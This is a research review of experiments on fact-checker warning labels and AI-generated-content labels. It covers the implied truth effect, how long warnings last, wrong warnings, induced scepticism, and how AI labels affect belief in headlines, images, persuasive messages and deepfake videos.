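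In Wack and Warren's sample from X, 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false ended up with a displayed note. Applying the formula at that level requires a large extrapolation from the experiments. With either experiment's numbers used in place of real-world ones, the formula predicts a net increase in the sharing of false posts. But X users who see so few notes may have little reason to infer anything from a missing one. The spillover would then be much smaller, and the prediction would fail.

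### An independent test

In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) tested untagged headlines in May 2017, two months before the accuracy experiment began. They had registered the question before seeing Pennycook and Rand's work on it, so their test was independent and not strictly a replication.

They recruited 2,994 people, also through Mechanical Turk. Apart from a group that saw no headlines, each participant rated three true headlines and six false ones. One group saw no tags, another saw "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" under four of the false headlines, and a third saw "Rated false" by the same two organisations. Half of each of these three groups first read a general warning, modelled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news, that did not single out any story.

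Both tags lowered belief more than the one in the accuracy experiment. On a scale from 1 to 4, "Disputed" lowered belief in tagged headlines by 0.24 points and "Rated false" lowered it by 0.34. Without a warning, people called 29% of false headlines somewhat or very accurate. That fell to 19% with "Disputed" and 16% with "Rated false". Clayton and colleagues think their participants may have been more alert because they had already judged a series of political statements as true or false.

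On a scale from 1 to 4, belief in the untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 when the other headlines were tagged "Disputed" and by 0.04 when they were tagged "Rated false". Neither change was statistically significant, but this does not clearly contradict the implied truth effect, because the estimates are almost the same as those of Pennycook and colleagues. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the changes are 0.007 and 0.013, compared with 0.011 in Pennycook and colleagues' work.

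Clayton and colleagues say they lacked the precision to detect such a small effect. Their standard errors were about 0.05 and 0.04, while the effect in the accuracy experiment would be 0.034 on their scale. If the true effect were that size, an experiment like theirs would produce a significant result only about 10% to 15% of the time. They would have needed roughly ten to fifteen times as many participants to raise that chance to 80%, the usual target.

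The null result for the "Disputed" tag has a confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.11, so a spillover more than about three times the size of Pennycook's is unlikely. The point estimates imply break-even coverage of 8% for "Disputed" and 11% for "Rated false". These figures are low mostly because the tags had strong direct effects. At the top of the confidence interval, though, break-even coverage for "Disputed" is 31%, so the data are compatible with both the one-third figure and no spillover.

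Averaging the two research groups' results, with each estimate weighted by its precision, would give Clayton and colleagues' "Disputed" result about 5% of the weight and leave the combined effect at 0.011. The evidence for an implied truth effect on belief comes almost entirely from one set of sessions in the summer of 2017.

The general warning lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08, but it also lowered belief in true ones by 0.12. Specific tags did not lower belief in true headlines. Among people who had read the general warning, "Rated false" tags on some headlines were associated with higher belief in the true ones, by about 0.17, which was enough to cancel the loss. Perhaps the warning had made people suspicious and the absence of a tag reassured them. That would be a useful implied truth effect, but the evidence for it is one significant interaction among several that the researchers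 tested, and it could easily be chance.

General suspicion can also hide an implied truth effect from researchers. Wack and Warren cite 2024 work by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checking, media literacy and news coverage of misinformation all made people doubt factual information too.

### Experiments that label most false posts

Experiments designed to measure how well warnings work are often poorly suited to finding spillover. They tend to put warnings on most of the false posts, which leaves few unlabelled false posts to measure it on. These experiments can still show how warnings affect belief in true posts, but an increase in that belief is welcome.

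Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Each compared people who saw no warnings with people who saw warnings on a high proportion of the false posts. On average, warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%. With so many false posts labelled, the direct effect is bound to dominate, and we can infer little from the result about a platform that labels one false post in fourteen, as X did in the sample above.

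*Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* tagged 60% of the misinformation posts in a simulated social media feed as false, and cautioned that the benefit would probably be weaker on a platform that tagged fewer. If there is an implied truth effect, the benefit could even reverse. Based on the sharing experiment's numbers, tagging 60% of false headlines would reduce their average sharing by 5.7 percentage points, while tagging 10% would increase it by 4.4 points.

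An experiment could show different groups the same headlines, with 10%, 30% or 60% of the false ones labelled, and let participants form their own idea of how much fact-checkers have covered. This would test whether the spillover shrinks as labels become rarer, the assumption on which the break-even figures depend most. The experiment would need a very large sample because the effect on belief seems to be so small. It would cost less to start with the unlabelled posts in existing experiments. Martel and Rand's data are online and cover nearly three times as many participants as the accuracy experiment.

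## How strong and lasting fact-checker warnings are

If warnings are weak or readers soon forget them, break-even coverage (the share of false headlines a platform has to label before the labels do any good overall) is higher. The strength of fact-checkers' warnings is also the natural benchmark for AI labels and for verdicts from language models.

### The size of the effect

Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed the research in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* and concluded that warnings reduce both belief in false posts and their spread, by an amount that depends on the label and the content. In Martel and Rand's own pooled experiments, warnings reduced belief by an average of 27.6% and sharing by an average of 24.7%. By comparison, Pennycook and colleagues' "disputed" tag reduced belief by 15%, and their "FALSE" stamp reduced sharing by 46%.

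Percentage reductions in belief are hard to compare between experiments because they depend on where the rating scale starts. If Pennycook and colleagues had scored their four answers from 1 to 4 instead of from 0 to 1, the same answers would have given a reduction of 6% instead of 15%. The percentage of headlines that people would share has a natural zero, so it avoids this problem.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest a smaller effect. *Do Heuristic Cues Affect Misinformation Sharing?* (Sun and Xie, 2026) combined 31 studies of five kinds of cue and found a correlation of −0.115 between fact-checking cues and the sharing of misinformation. If the groups with and without the cue were equal in size, they would differ by about 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. Anxiety was associated with more sharing, with a correlation of 0.343. For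 AI-generated misinformation, the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarises a 2026 meta-analysis with 33,801 participants, in which content labels modestly reduced credibility on average but the effect varied widely.

Zhang, a communication researcher at the University of Iowa, tested two types of Twitter warning on a false post about immigration. Neither had a measurable direct effect on the post's credibility or on people's intention to share it.

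Meta's own figure is much higher. At least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who are about to share a false post change their minds when they see the warning, according to *Fact-checking works* (2024) by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es. But this figure has no comparison group. Some people would abandon a post if any extra screen interrupted them, so the effect of the fact-check must be smaller than 53%.

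### Readers who distrust fact-checkers

In the United States, the people who see the most misinformation also trust fact-checkers the least, on average. If warnings worked only on people who trust fact-checkers, they would tend to fail for the people who see the most misinformation.

Martel and Rand first asked 1,000 social media users eight questions about their trust in fact-checkers. Republicans trusted them less than Democrats did, especially Republicans who knew more about news, reasoned more analytically and had better web skills. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) describes the 21 experiments that followed, ten on belief and eleven on sharing, in which participants each judged 12 to 36 headlines. Among people with low trust in fact-checkers, warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. MIT Sloan's *Warning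 labels from fact checkers work* (2024) adds that the effect held even in the least trusting quarter of participants, with no sign that warnings backfired.

Among readers with little trust in fact-checkers, warnings had less than half of their average effect on belief, but about two-thirds of their average effect on sharing. This pattern fits well with one of Martel and Rand's explanations, that sharing a story marked false can damage a person's reputation with friends who trust fact-checkers, whatever the person thinks of the label.

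Their other explanations have different implications for new kinds of labeller. Some Republicans may repeat their party leaders' distrust of fact-checkers without sharing it. In that case, the experiments provide little evidence about how people would respond to a labeller they sincerely distrust. Or the warning may prompt people to look harder at the headline, and then a label from almost anyone might work. People may also accept a particular verdict while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, or trust fact-checkers' skill but not their choice of what to check.

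In the Bayesian model, even readers with little trust in fact-checkers should respond to a warning. A suspicious reader might think that fact-checkers flag 60% of the false headlines they check and 30% of the true ones. A warning should still lower this reader's belief in a headline from 50% to 33%, compared with 2% for the trusting reader in the first worked example. The suspicious reader should also find a missing warning less reassuring. If fact-checkers check a fifth of headlines, belief in an unlabelled one rises to 52%, compared with 55% for the trusting reader. Distrust shrinks the direct effect and the spillover by about the same proportion, so break-even coverage stays at 9%.

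Distrust of how fact-checkers choose stories is a more complicated case. A Republican who thinks fact-checkers are competent but look for Republican mistakes has good reason to believe a pro-Republican story without a warning, but would learn almost nothing from a missing warning on a pro-Democratic story. Pennycook and colleagues found no such asymmetry on average, but it might still exist among readers with this suspicion.

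Some evidence suggests that warnings don't work for everyone. *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* tested "disputed" tags on Donald Trump's false posts about the 2020 election. PsyPost's *Disputed tags on election misinformation can backfire among Trump supporters* reports that the tags backfired among people who had voted for Trump and barely affected Biden voters, who hardly believed the claims to begin with. This was a harder test than an ordinary headline experiment because Trump voters had to choose between a label and a politician they supported. The result may not apply to most false news, since the participants came from a single online recruitment platform and the claims concerned an unusually bitter election.

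Who applies the label also seems to matter, though the evidence is mixed. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites an experiment by Yaqub and colleagues in which fact-checkers' labels deterred sharing more than labels attributed to news media, the public or AI.

### What remains after a week or a month

Most experiments measure belief while the warning is still on the screen, but people may see the same claim weeks later without the warning.

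In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues had 2,683 people rate 18 true and 18 false headlines, then rate them again a week later with no tags. In the first session, a control group saw no tags, while the others saw a "true" or "false" tag for every headline, either just before it, alongside it or just after it. A week later, tags shown after the headlines had reduced misclassification by 25.3%, and those shown alongside had reduced it by 8.6%. Tags shown beforehand had slightly increased mistakes in one experiment and slightly reduced them in the other.

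Brashier and colleagues think people remember a tag better when it comes after the headline, because it works like feedback on a guess. But showing the tag after the headline rather than alongside it helped mainly with true headlines. For false headlines, the difference could easily be due to chance, so a platform that labels only false posts would probably gain much less from delaying the label.

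Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, found that little of the warnings' effect remained after two weeks. They showed participants 12 true headlines and three false ones they had invented, and warned everyone about all three false ones. One group had to click through a warning that covered the headline, as on Facebook. Another saw the warning below the headline, and a third saw it only after rating the headline. The third group's first ratings therefore show how much people believed the false headlines before any warning.

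The covering warning was very effective at first, lowering belief on a five-point scale by 1.28 points for false stories that suited the participant's politics and by 0.73 for those that did not. Before any warning, participants rated the congenial stories 0.63 points higher than the others, and the cover reduced this gap to 0.08. Two weeks later, the gap was back to about 0.50, with no significant difference between the groups. People who had seen the covering warning believed the stories about as much as people who had learned the truth afterwards. In the end, the 418 people who completed both sessions judged an average of 1.36 of the three invented stories true. A fifth also remembered seeing at least one of them outside the survey, even though the stories had been made up for the study.

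Grady and colleagues had no group without a correction, because they considered it unethical to leave anyone believing invented claims for two weeks. The warnings may therefore have retained some benefit that the experiment could not detect.

A newer study does find a lasting benefit. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) corrected some false headlines but not others, then retested one group of participants after a week and another after a month. Belief in the corrected headlines rose again in both groups but stayed lower than belief in the uncorrected ones. Repeating the false claim with a label, the format closest to a platform's warning, lost more of its effect over a month than over a week. Corrections lasted best when they also gave the true facts.

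Participants also became worse at remembering which headlines the researchers had corrected, which suggests that belief returns partly because people forget the correction. They had looked at each correction for at least eight seconds, so the effect of a label that someone scrolls past in a feed may fade faster.

### What forgetting means for headlines without a warning

These studies followed the effect of warnings over time, but not the spillover. Brashier and colleagues tagged every headline outside the control group, and Grady and colleagues warned people about every false headline. In Grady and colleagues' experiment, ratings of the true headlines, which had no warnings, did not change over the two weeks or differ between groups. But every group saw three warnings, so the results do not show whether warnings had initially raised belief in the true headlines.

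Wahlheim and colleagues included uncorrected false headlines, but every participant saw some corrections. Belief in the uncorrected headlines rose slightly between the immediate test and the one a week later. Repetition alone could explain this, because people tend to find a claim more credible when they have seen it before.

The implied truth effect might well last longer than the warning effect. Someone who forgets a warning loses a reason to disbelieve the story, while someone who read an unlabelled story may still remember it as plausible. If the warning effect in the accuracy experiment later halved and the implied truth effect stayed the same, break-even coverage would rise from 26% to 41%. If both faded at the same rate, break-even coverage would stay at 26%.

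A false story often reappears in another account's post or on another platform, where it may have no label. A reader who has forgotten the first warning may then take the missing label as a sign that the story is true, so the story loses the warning effect and gains from the implied truth effect. To prevent this, a platform would have to find and label the copies too.

It matters less for sharing if a warning's effect fades, because the label only has to influence people when they decide whether to share the post. A platform that mainly wants to slow a story's spread can therefore accept a short-lived effect, as long as it labels the story before most of the sharing happens.

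### Wrong warnings on true news

Fact-checkers and other labellers sometimes put warnings on accurate material. In April 2017, researchers tested how a wrong warning affects people's memory of a political event. They showed 434 Americans a four-minute video of speeches in Congress, followed by a news article about the speeches. The article was accurate, partly false or too vague to help. Half the participants then read a warning that some of the article was inaccurate, and everyone took a test on 20 facts from the video.

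People who read the vague article without a warning answered 59% of the questions correctly. Those who read the accurate article got 72% to 76% right, depending on the set of questions, but only 68% to 70% when it came with a wrong warning. The wrong warning removed between a third and a half of the accurate article's benefit, although this loss was statistically significant for only one of the two sets of questions. The warning also lowered the article's credibility whether or not the article contained errors.

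When the article was partly false, a warning reduced how often people chose its false details from 33% to 25%. It raised correct answers only from 46% to 52%, below the 59% for people who had read the vague article. The warnings applied to a whole article and the test measured memory, so the figures do not apply directly to labels on headlines. The results do suggest that people discount accurate information along with false information when a warning does not specify what is wrong.

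Someone could also deliberately use warning labels to discredit authentic content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hameleers and Marquart in which malicious misinformation labels reduced the credibility of authentic content.

The number of wrong warnings a labeller issues depends on what it checks as well as how often it errs. Fact-checkers mostly choose suspicious claims, so they have few chances to flag a true headline by mistake, while a labeller that checks everything has many. In a hypothetical feed of 950 true headlines and 50 false ones, a model that catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones would issue 45 correct warnings and 95 wrong ones. If the feed had equal numbers of true and false headlines, only a tenth of the same model's warnings would be wrong.

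### Suspicion of true and false news alike

Even correct warnings may make people more suspicious of other news. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants read two posts on a mock Facebook page and then rated the accuracy of true and false claims. The posts contained fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, depending on the group. A control group saw none of these.

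The fact-checks came in two versions, one stressing who had made the false claim and the other stressing the claim itself. In the United States, the version about the speaker lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 points and in true claims by 0.11, while the version about the claim lowered belief in false claims by 0.37. In Poland, the version about the claim lowered belief in false claims by 0.29 and in true ones by 0.16. News coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false claims by less relative to true ones. In the United States, it lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 or 0.27, depending on the version, and in true claims by about 0.13 in both versions.

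Only the American fact-checks improved discernment, and in Hong Kong none of the interventions significantly affected belief. When Hoes and colleagues questioned the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the added suspicion of true claims.

PsyPost's *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust* describes an experiment in which warnings about misinformation made people rate factual news as less credible, while fact-checks did not. Clayton and colleagues similarly found that a general warning reduced belief in true headlines, but their specific tags did not.

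In Pennycook and colleagues' accuracy experiment, tagging some headlines slightly raised belief in true ones, whereas the fact-checks in Hoes and colleagues' study sometimes lowered belief in true claims. The studies' designs may explain the difference. In the accuracy experiment, any headline might have carried a tag, so the absence of one was informative. Hoes and colleagues showed people fact-checks first and then asked about claims in a survey, where nobody had reason to expect a label, so the fact-checks could make participants more suspicious but the absence of a label could not reassure them.

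On a platform, suspicion and reassurance can affect the same reader, and an experiment measures only their net effect. That net effect is the right figure for predicting what people believe while they are looking at the feed. But if suspicion fades within a week, as it did in the American follow-up, while readers keep assuming that someone checks the news, the implied truth effect could later be larger than the one measured in a single session.

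Suspicion can offset the implied truth effect by making people less likely to believe the false posts that fact-checkers miss, but it also makes them less likely to believe true posts. Hoes and colleagues point out that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation. In a feed with 95 true posts for every five false ones, an equal loss of belief in every post would reduce total belief in true posts 19 times as much as total belief in false ones.

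## Experiments on content labelled as AI-generated

An AI label describes only an item's origin, but in most experiments it also made readers trust the item slightly less. A few found no effect, and in one the label made false posts more credible. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers used different material and asked different questions, and because some participants never noticed the label.

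### A small penalty for true and false headlines

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines formatted as Facebook posts, half of them true. Each headline had two versions, the original and one ChatGPT wrote from the full article, and every participant saw a mixture. Some groups saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on some or all of the AI-written headlines. Another group saw "False" labels on all the false headlines, and a control group saw no labels. Half of the participants rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 6, and the others said how likely they were to share it.

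Labelling the AI-written headlines lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points, and the effect was similar for true and false headlines. The "False" label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.58 points, nearly three times as much. When they combined accuracy and sharing, Altay and Gilardi estimated an effect of 2.66 percentage points for the AI label and 9.33 for the "False" label.

In one condition the researchers put AI labels on headlines that humans had written. Accuracy ratings for these headlines fell by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison group, so a wrong label lowered ratings about as much as a correct one. Participants were evidently responding to the label rather than the text. Without labels, they had rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, so labelling the AI versions almost exactly cancelled this advantage.

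A British experiment with a better sample found a similar penalty. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed 3,861 adults from a panel that recruits people at random from postal addresses, whereas most such studies rely on volunteers from online marketplaces. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. The equivalent drops in Altay and Gilardi's two experiments were 4.2% and 2.4% of the range. The evidence for a small penalty on news text is therefore fairly consistent.

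### What readers think the label means

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, in March 2024, tested why people rate labelled headlines lower. One group saw AI labels without an explanation, as on most platforms. Three other groups each got a different definition of "AI-generated". In the weak version, a journalist had chosen the topic and written the article, and AI had polished the text. In the medium version, AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. In the strong version, AI had chosen the topic and written everything.

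Labels with no definition and labels with the strong definition each lowered ratings by about 0.1 points compared with a control group that saw no labels. Labels with the weak or medium definition did not lower ratings significantly. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people who see an unexplained label assume that AI did all the work without human supervision. Participants' answers support this, since when asked what "AI-generated" usually means, they agreed most with "AI wrote the whole article".

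However, some of the recovery with the weak definition could come from readers learning that a journalist wrote the article, and not only from the correction of a wrong assumption. Readers didn't know this about the unlabelled headlines, since none of the headlines named a source. Altay and Gilardi also cite an experiment by Toff and Simon in which labelled articles lost much less trust if they listed the sources the AI had used. Such a list also gives readers a new reason to trust the text.

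A label that explains what the AI did seems to avoid most of the penalty, but platforms can seldom provide that explanation. Metadata may show that someone used an AI tool, but not whether a journalist checked the result. Altay and Gilardi expect people to read vague labels such as "AI info" as meaning that AI did everything.

Unfamiliarity with generative AI may also contribute to the penalty. Half of Wang and colleagues' participants read a short, neutral explanation of the technology and its use by news organisations before they read the article. The researchers expected the explanation to make the label more damaging, but the label lowered perceived accuracy by only about 0.08 points among people who had read it, compared with about 0.24 among those who had not. This was one of several interactions they tested, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, the penalty should shrink as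 people get used to AI. Most of the experiments in this section took place in 2023 and 2024, and 53% of the people Wang and colleagues asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or were unsure. Altay and Gilardi point out that the penalty could also grow if people come to associate AI mainly with deception.

### Lower belief without better discernment

In the feed with the flooded town, suppose that readers rate an accurate flood report with an AI-made picture at 0.60 for accuracy, and a false story with an AI-made video of a dam bursting at 0.30. Discernment, the difference between the two ratings, is 0.30. If an AI label on each lowers its rating by 0.04, roughly the penalty in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, the ratings fall to 0.56 and 0.26. Readers believe the false story less but are no better at telling it from the true one, because discernment is still 0.30. A "False"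 label on the dam story alone would lower its rating by about 0.12 and raise discernment to 0.42. If the person who posted the dam video removed the metadata and only the flood picture got an AI label, discernment would fall to 0.26.

AI labels can still improve discernment across a whole feed if AI-made items are false more often than others, because the labels then lower average belief in false items more than in true ones. In the earlier invented feed, 60% of AI-made items and 20% of human-made items were false. If every AI-made item were labelled and each label lowered belief by 0.04, average belief would fall by 0.027 for false items and 0.010 for true ones. Discernment would improve, but by less than 0.02. Labels could not improve discernment this way in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, because the AI-written and human-written headlines were false equally often.

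An experiment in China found that AI labels made people worse at telling accurate posts from false ones. In the spring of 2024, researchers showed 433 people eight posts about food safety and disease in the style of the social media platform Weibo. GPT-4 had written all of them, four accurate and four based on rumours that experts had debunked. A random selection of the posts carried a red notice that they had been detected as AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale, but raised that of the false ones.

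The researchers suggest that people regard AI as objective but cold, and that the label therefore makes a bare factual claim seem more authoritative and a careful explanation less convincing. They also think Chinese audiences are more favourable to AI than Western ones. Participants with more negative views of AI lowered their ratings of the accurate posts more and, on one of the two topics, raised their ratings of the false posts less.

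A simpler explanation is that the notice made people less sure of their judgement, which moved their ratings towards the middle of the scale. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so almost any loss of confidence would lower ratings of the accurate posts and raise ratings of the false ones. But Altay and Gilardi's false headlines lost credibility along with the true ones, so this explanation cannot hold generally. The Chinese result comes from only eight posts on two topics and needs a replication before others rely on it heavily.

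Attitudes to AI seem to vary by country. Altay and Gilardi cite a survey by Epstein and colleagues in which Americans said they would feel negatively about people who shared AI-generated content, while Mexicans and Brazilians said they would feel positively. The penalty found in the United States and Britain may therefore be smaller elsewhere, or reversed.

### Pictures and the choice of wording

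An AI label would presumably reduce the credibility of a picture more than that of a headline. People treat a photograph as evidence that something happened, and a picture loses that value if software made it. A headline is an assertion regardless of who or what wrote it.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested labels on AI-generated pictures that had circulated online and that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Across two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one post. They first said how likely they were to share it or engage with it in other ways, then did an unrelated task, and then rated their belief in the post's claim.

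In the first experiment, with 3,223 people, the process-based label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for the harm-based label "Manipulated" and 0.23 for "False". The AI label had about 60% of the effect of the "False" label, compared with a little over a third for the accuracy of headlines. This fits the idea that origin matters more for pictures than for headlines, but the margins of error are wide, and the difference between "AI-generated" and "False" could be due to chance.

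"Manipulated" was about twice as effective as "AI-generated", a statistically significant difference. The second experiment does not support the broader conclusion that harm-based labels are twice as strong as process-based ones. Wittenberg and colleagues gave 4,356 new participants labels built from three statements: that the image was generated using AI, that it was edited or digitally altered, and that it could mislead people. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with no label. The figures in the first three rows follow from the averages and interactions the researchers report.

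| Label | Belief in the claim | Credibility of the image |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| "Altered" | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| "Misleading" | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| "Misleading" and "AI-generated" | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| "Misleading" and "altered" | −0.28 | −0.39 |

In this experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief in the claim about as much as "misleading" did. The exact words probably matter more than their category. "Manipulated" implies that somebody forged the picture, while "could mislead people" is rather mild. Combining the two kinds of statement worked best, although the effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

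The table also fits the two-step inference described earlier, from origin to truth. The labels "AI-generated" and "altered" lowered the credibility of the image more than belief in the claim, while "misleading" lowered both about equally. But the differences between the columns are small for an experiment of this size, and Wittenberg and colleagues did not set out to test them.

Participants did not separate the content's origin from its truth. In the second experiment, they said the label "AI-generated" was more helpful than "misleading" for understanding whether the content was true. Participants in the first experiment, however, rated the AI label as less helpful for this than any of the other three.

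All of the posts were misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the label "AI-generated" would also reduce belief in a true story illustrated with an AI-made picture, as Altay and Gilardi's results suggest it would. The figures also don't capture one advantage of the label "misleading", which is that a platform using it correctly will not put it on such a picture.

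### Belief and sharing

The label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the misleading posts but had almost no effect on sharing. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, it reduced people's stated willingness to share by 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, neither of them statistically significant. The other three labels in the first experiment all measurably reduced sharing. Altay and Gilardi's labels on AI-written headlines reduced sharing intentions by 0.12 and 0.10 points on a six-point scale, also not significantly. All four estimates are negative, so the labels may have a small effect on sharing that these experiments could not reliably detect.

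Altay and Gilardi suggest that sharing had little room to fall because most people were already unwilling to share the headlines. The average answer was 2.29 on a scale that starts at 1. But the "False" label reduced sharing by 0.52 points in the same experiment, so sharing could have fallen further than it did with the AI label.

A better explanation may be the risk to a person's reputation, which Martel and Rand suggested for stories marked false. Sharing an AI-made picture carries less of that risk, since it may only suggest that someone found the picture funny or striking. In the survey by Epstein and colleagues, Americans said they would feel worse about someone who posted content labelled "Manipulated" or "Not real" than about someone who posted content labelled "AI-generated". A platform that wants to slow the spread of a fake picture therefore has a stronger reason to use harm-based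 wording than one that only wants people to know it is fake.

### Labels that readers miss

A label can also fail because people don't see it. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 774 people read a short text about nutrition. Some were told that AI had produced it, and others got no information about the source. The groups did not differ in how trustworthy, interesting or understandable they found the text, or in whether they would follow its advice or share it. But only 41.5% of the AI group noticed the source. Those with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to notice it.

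This makes the null result hard to interpret, because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on people who noticed the information. Suppose the information lowered their trust by 0.3 standard deviations and did not affect anyone else's. Average trust across the whole group would then fall by only about 0.12 standard deviations. An experiment with 774 people split into two equal groups would detect a difference that small only about 40% of the time.

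Other researchers made their labels harder to overlook. The Chinese notice was red and stood above the text. Wittenberg and colleagues used a small banner below the picture, and some of their participants said they had not noticed it at first, even though they saw only one post. People who scroll through a long feed presumably miss more labels. Seeing a mix of AI and human labels may help them notice. Altay and Gilardi cite an experiment by Longoni and colleagues in which an AI label, compared with a human one, lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines by 1.9 percentage points when participants saw only one kind of label and by 3.6 points when they saw both.

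Missed labels also matter for the implied authenticity effect. A reader who knows that the platform labels AI content, but overlooks the label on one fake picture, will treat that picture as unlabelled and may trust it more. If a platform labels a third of AI-made items and readers notice 41.5% of the labels, they see a label on only about 14% of all AI-made items.

### Doubting the author but accepting the argument

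In Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, labelling a message as AI-generated made no measurable difference to its persuasiveness, although almost all participants noticed and believed the label. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans a message that argued for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told a third of the participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, a third that a human policy expert did, and the rest nothing about the author.

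On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support differed by 0.1 points between the AI-label and unlabelled groups (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the messages' effect. Yet 94.6% of the AI-label group believed that AI wrote the messages, compared with 31% of the unlabelled group.

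Wang and colleagues also measured support for a policy, basic income. Their AI label made people think an article on it was less accurate and made them slightly less interested in the policy, but did not change how likely they were to support it. The results of the two experiments are therefore consistent on persuasion and differ only on perceived accuracy, which did not change significantly in Gallegos and colleagues' study.

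The difference may have arisen because Gallegos and colleagues described the AI as an expert, which could have offset any distrust, whereas Wang and colleagues simply named ChatGPT. Gallegos and colleagues may also have used too small a sample. They planned it to detect a three-point difference in support, and perceived accuracy fell by only about two to four points on a 100-point scale in the other experiments.

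Readers probably rely less on the source when judging an argument than when judging a factual claim, because they can evaluate the argument themselves. A reader can agree that athletes deserve a share of the money they bring in without trusting whoever wrote the argument. Readers of a headline about an event they didn't witness have little to go on except the source, so AI labels should matter more for factual claims. Gallegos and colleagues' messages were also accurate, so it would not obviously have been better if the label had made them less persuasive.

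### Deepfakes that people know are fake

A confession should have no influence on people who know it is fake, since it is then no evidence of anything. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Software had replaced the confessing actor's face with another actor's. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

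In the second experiment, 86.5% of people who saw the deepfake without a warning judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason. With the warning, 47.1% did, compared with 10.4% in the control group. The warning removed about half of the video's influence. In the third experiment, which used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, the share fell from 87.5% without a warning to 56.0% with one.

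Some of these people may not have believed the warning, but between 45% and 54% of participants who had read a warning and agreed that the video was fake still used the video to conclude that the person was guilty.

It is hard to know how far this applies to real deepfakes. John Carter does not exist, so participants judged a fictional man by a video that was fake within the fiction. Some may have judged him as they would a film character, who can be guilty in the story even though an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this possibility but saw no sign of it in participants' written explanations. Participants also knew nothing else about Carter, whereas people usually know something about a real politician.

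The reduction from 86.5% to 47.1% is large compared with those in the other experiments in this section, probably because participants had to read the warning before they watched a single video. Still, the results show that even a prominent and specific warning does not prevent all of the damage.

The warnings also affected genuine footage. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the deepfake warning on a real recording of the bribery confession, the share who judged Carter guilty because of it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. For the influencer's real confession, the share fell only from 83.3% to 78.9%. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the share for the fake bribery video to 62.5%, even though it did not make people more likely to think the video was fake. Such a reminder seems to make people reluctant to rely on any video, which is a drawback if most videos they see are real.

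*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two more experiments, which again found that a specific warning only partly reduced the effect of a fake accusation. The researchers also tried to make the witness in the video seem less trustworthy, but this did not make the warning more effective. In one experiment the warning reduced judgements of guilt more when the witness seemed highly credible, perhaps because a credible witness had persuaded more people in the first place.

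### The pooled evidence

The meta-analysis that the Social Science Research Council summarised comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium based in Switzerland. It pools 60 effects from 24 publications on AI-generated misinformation. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) reports a reduction in credibility of 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. This range is for information people receive before they see the misinformation, not for labels. An example is a short explanation of how AI systems generate content and why they make errors.

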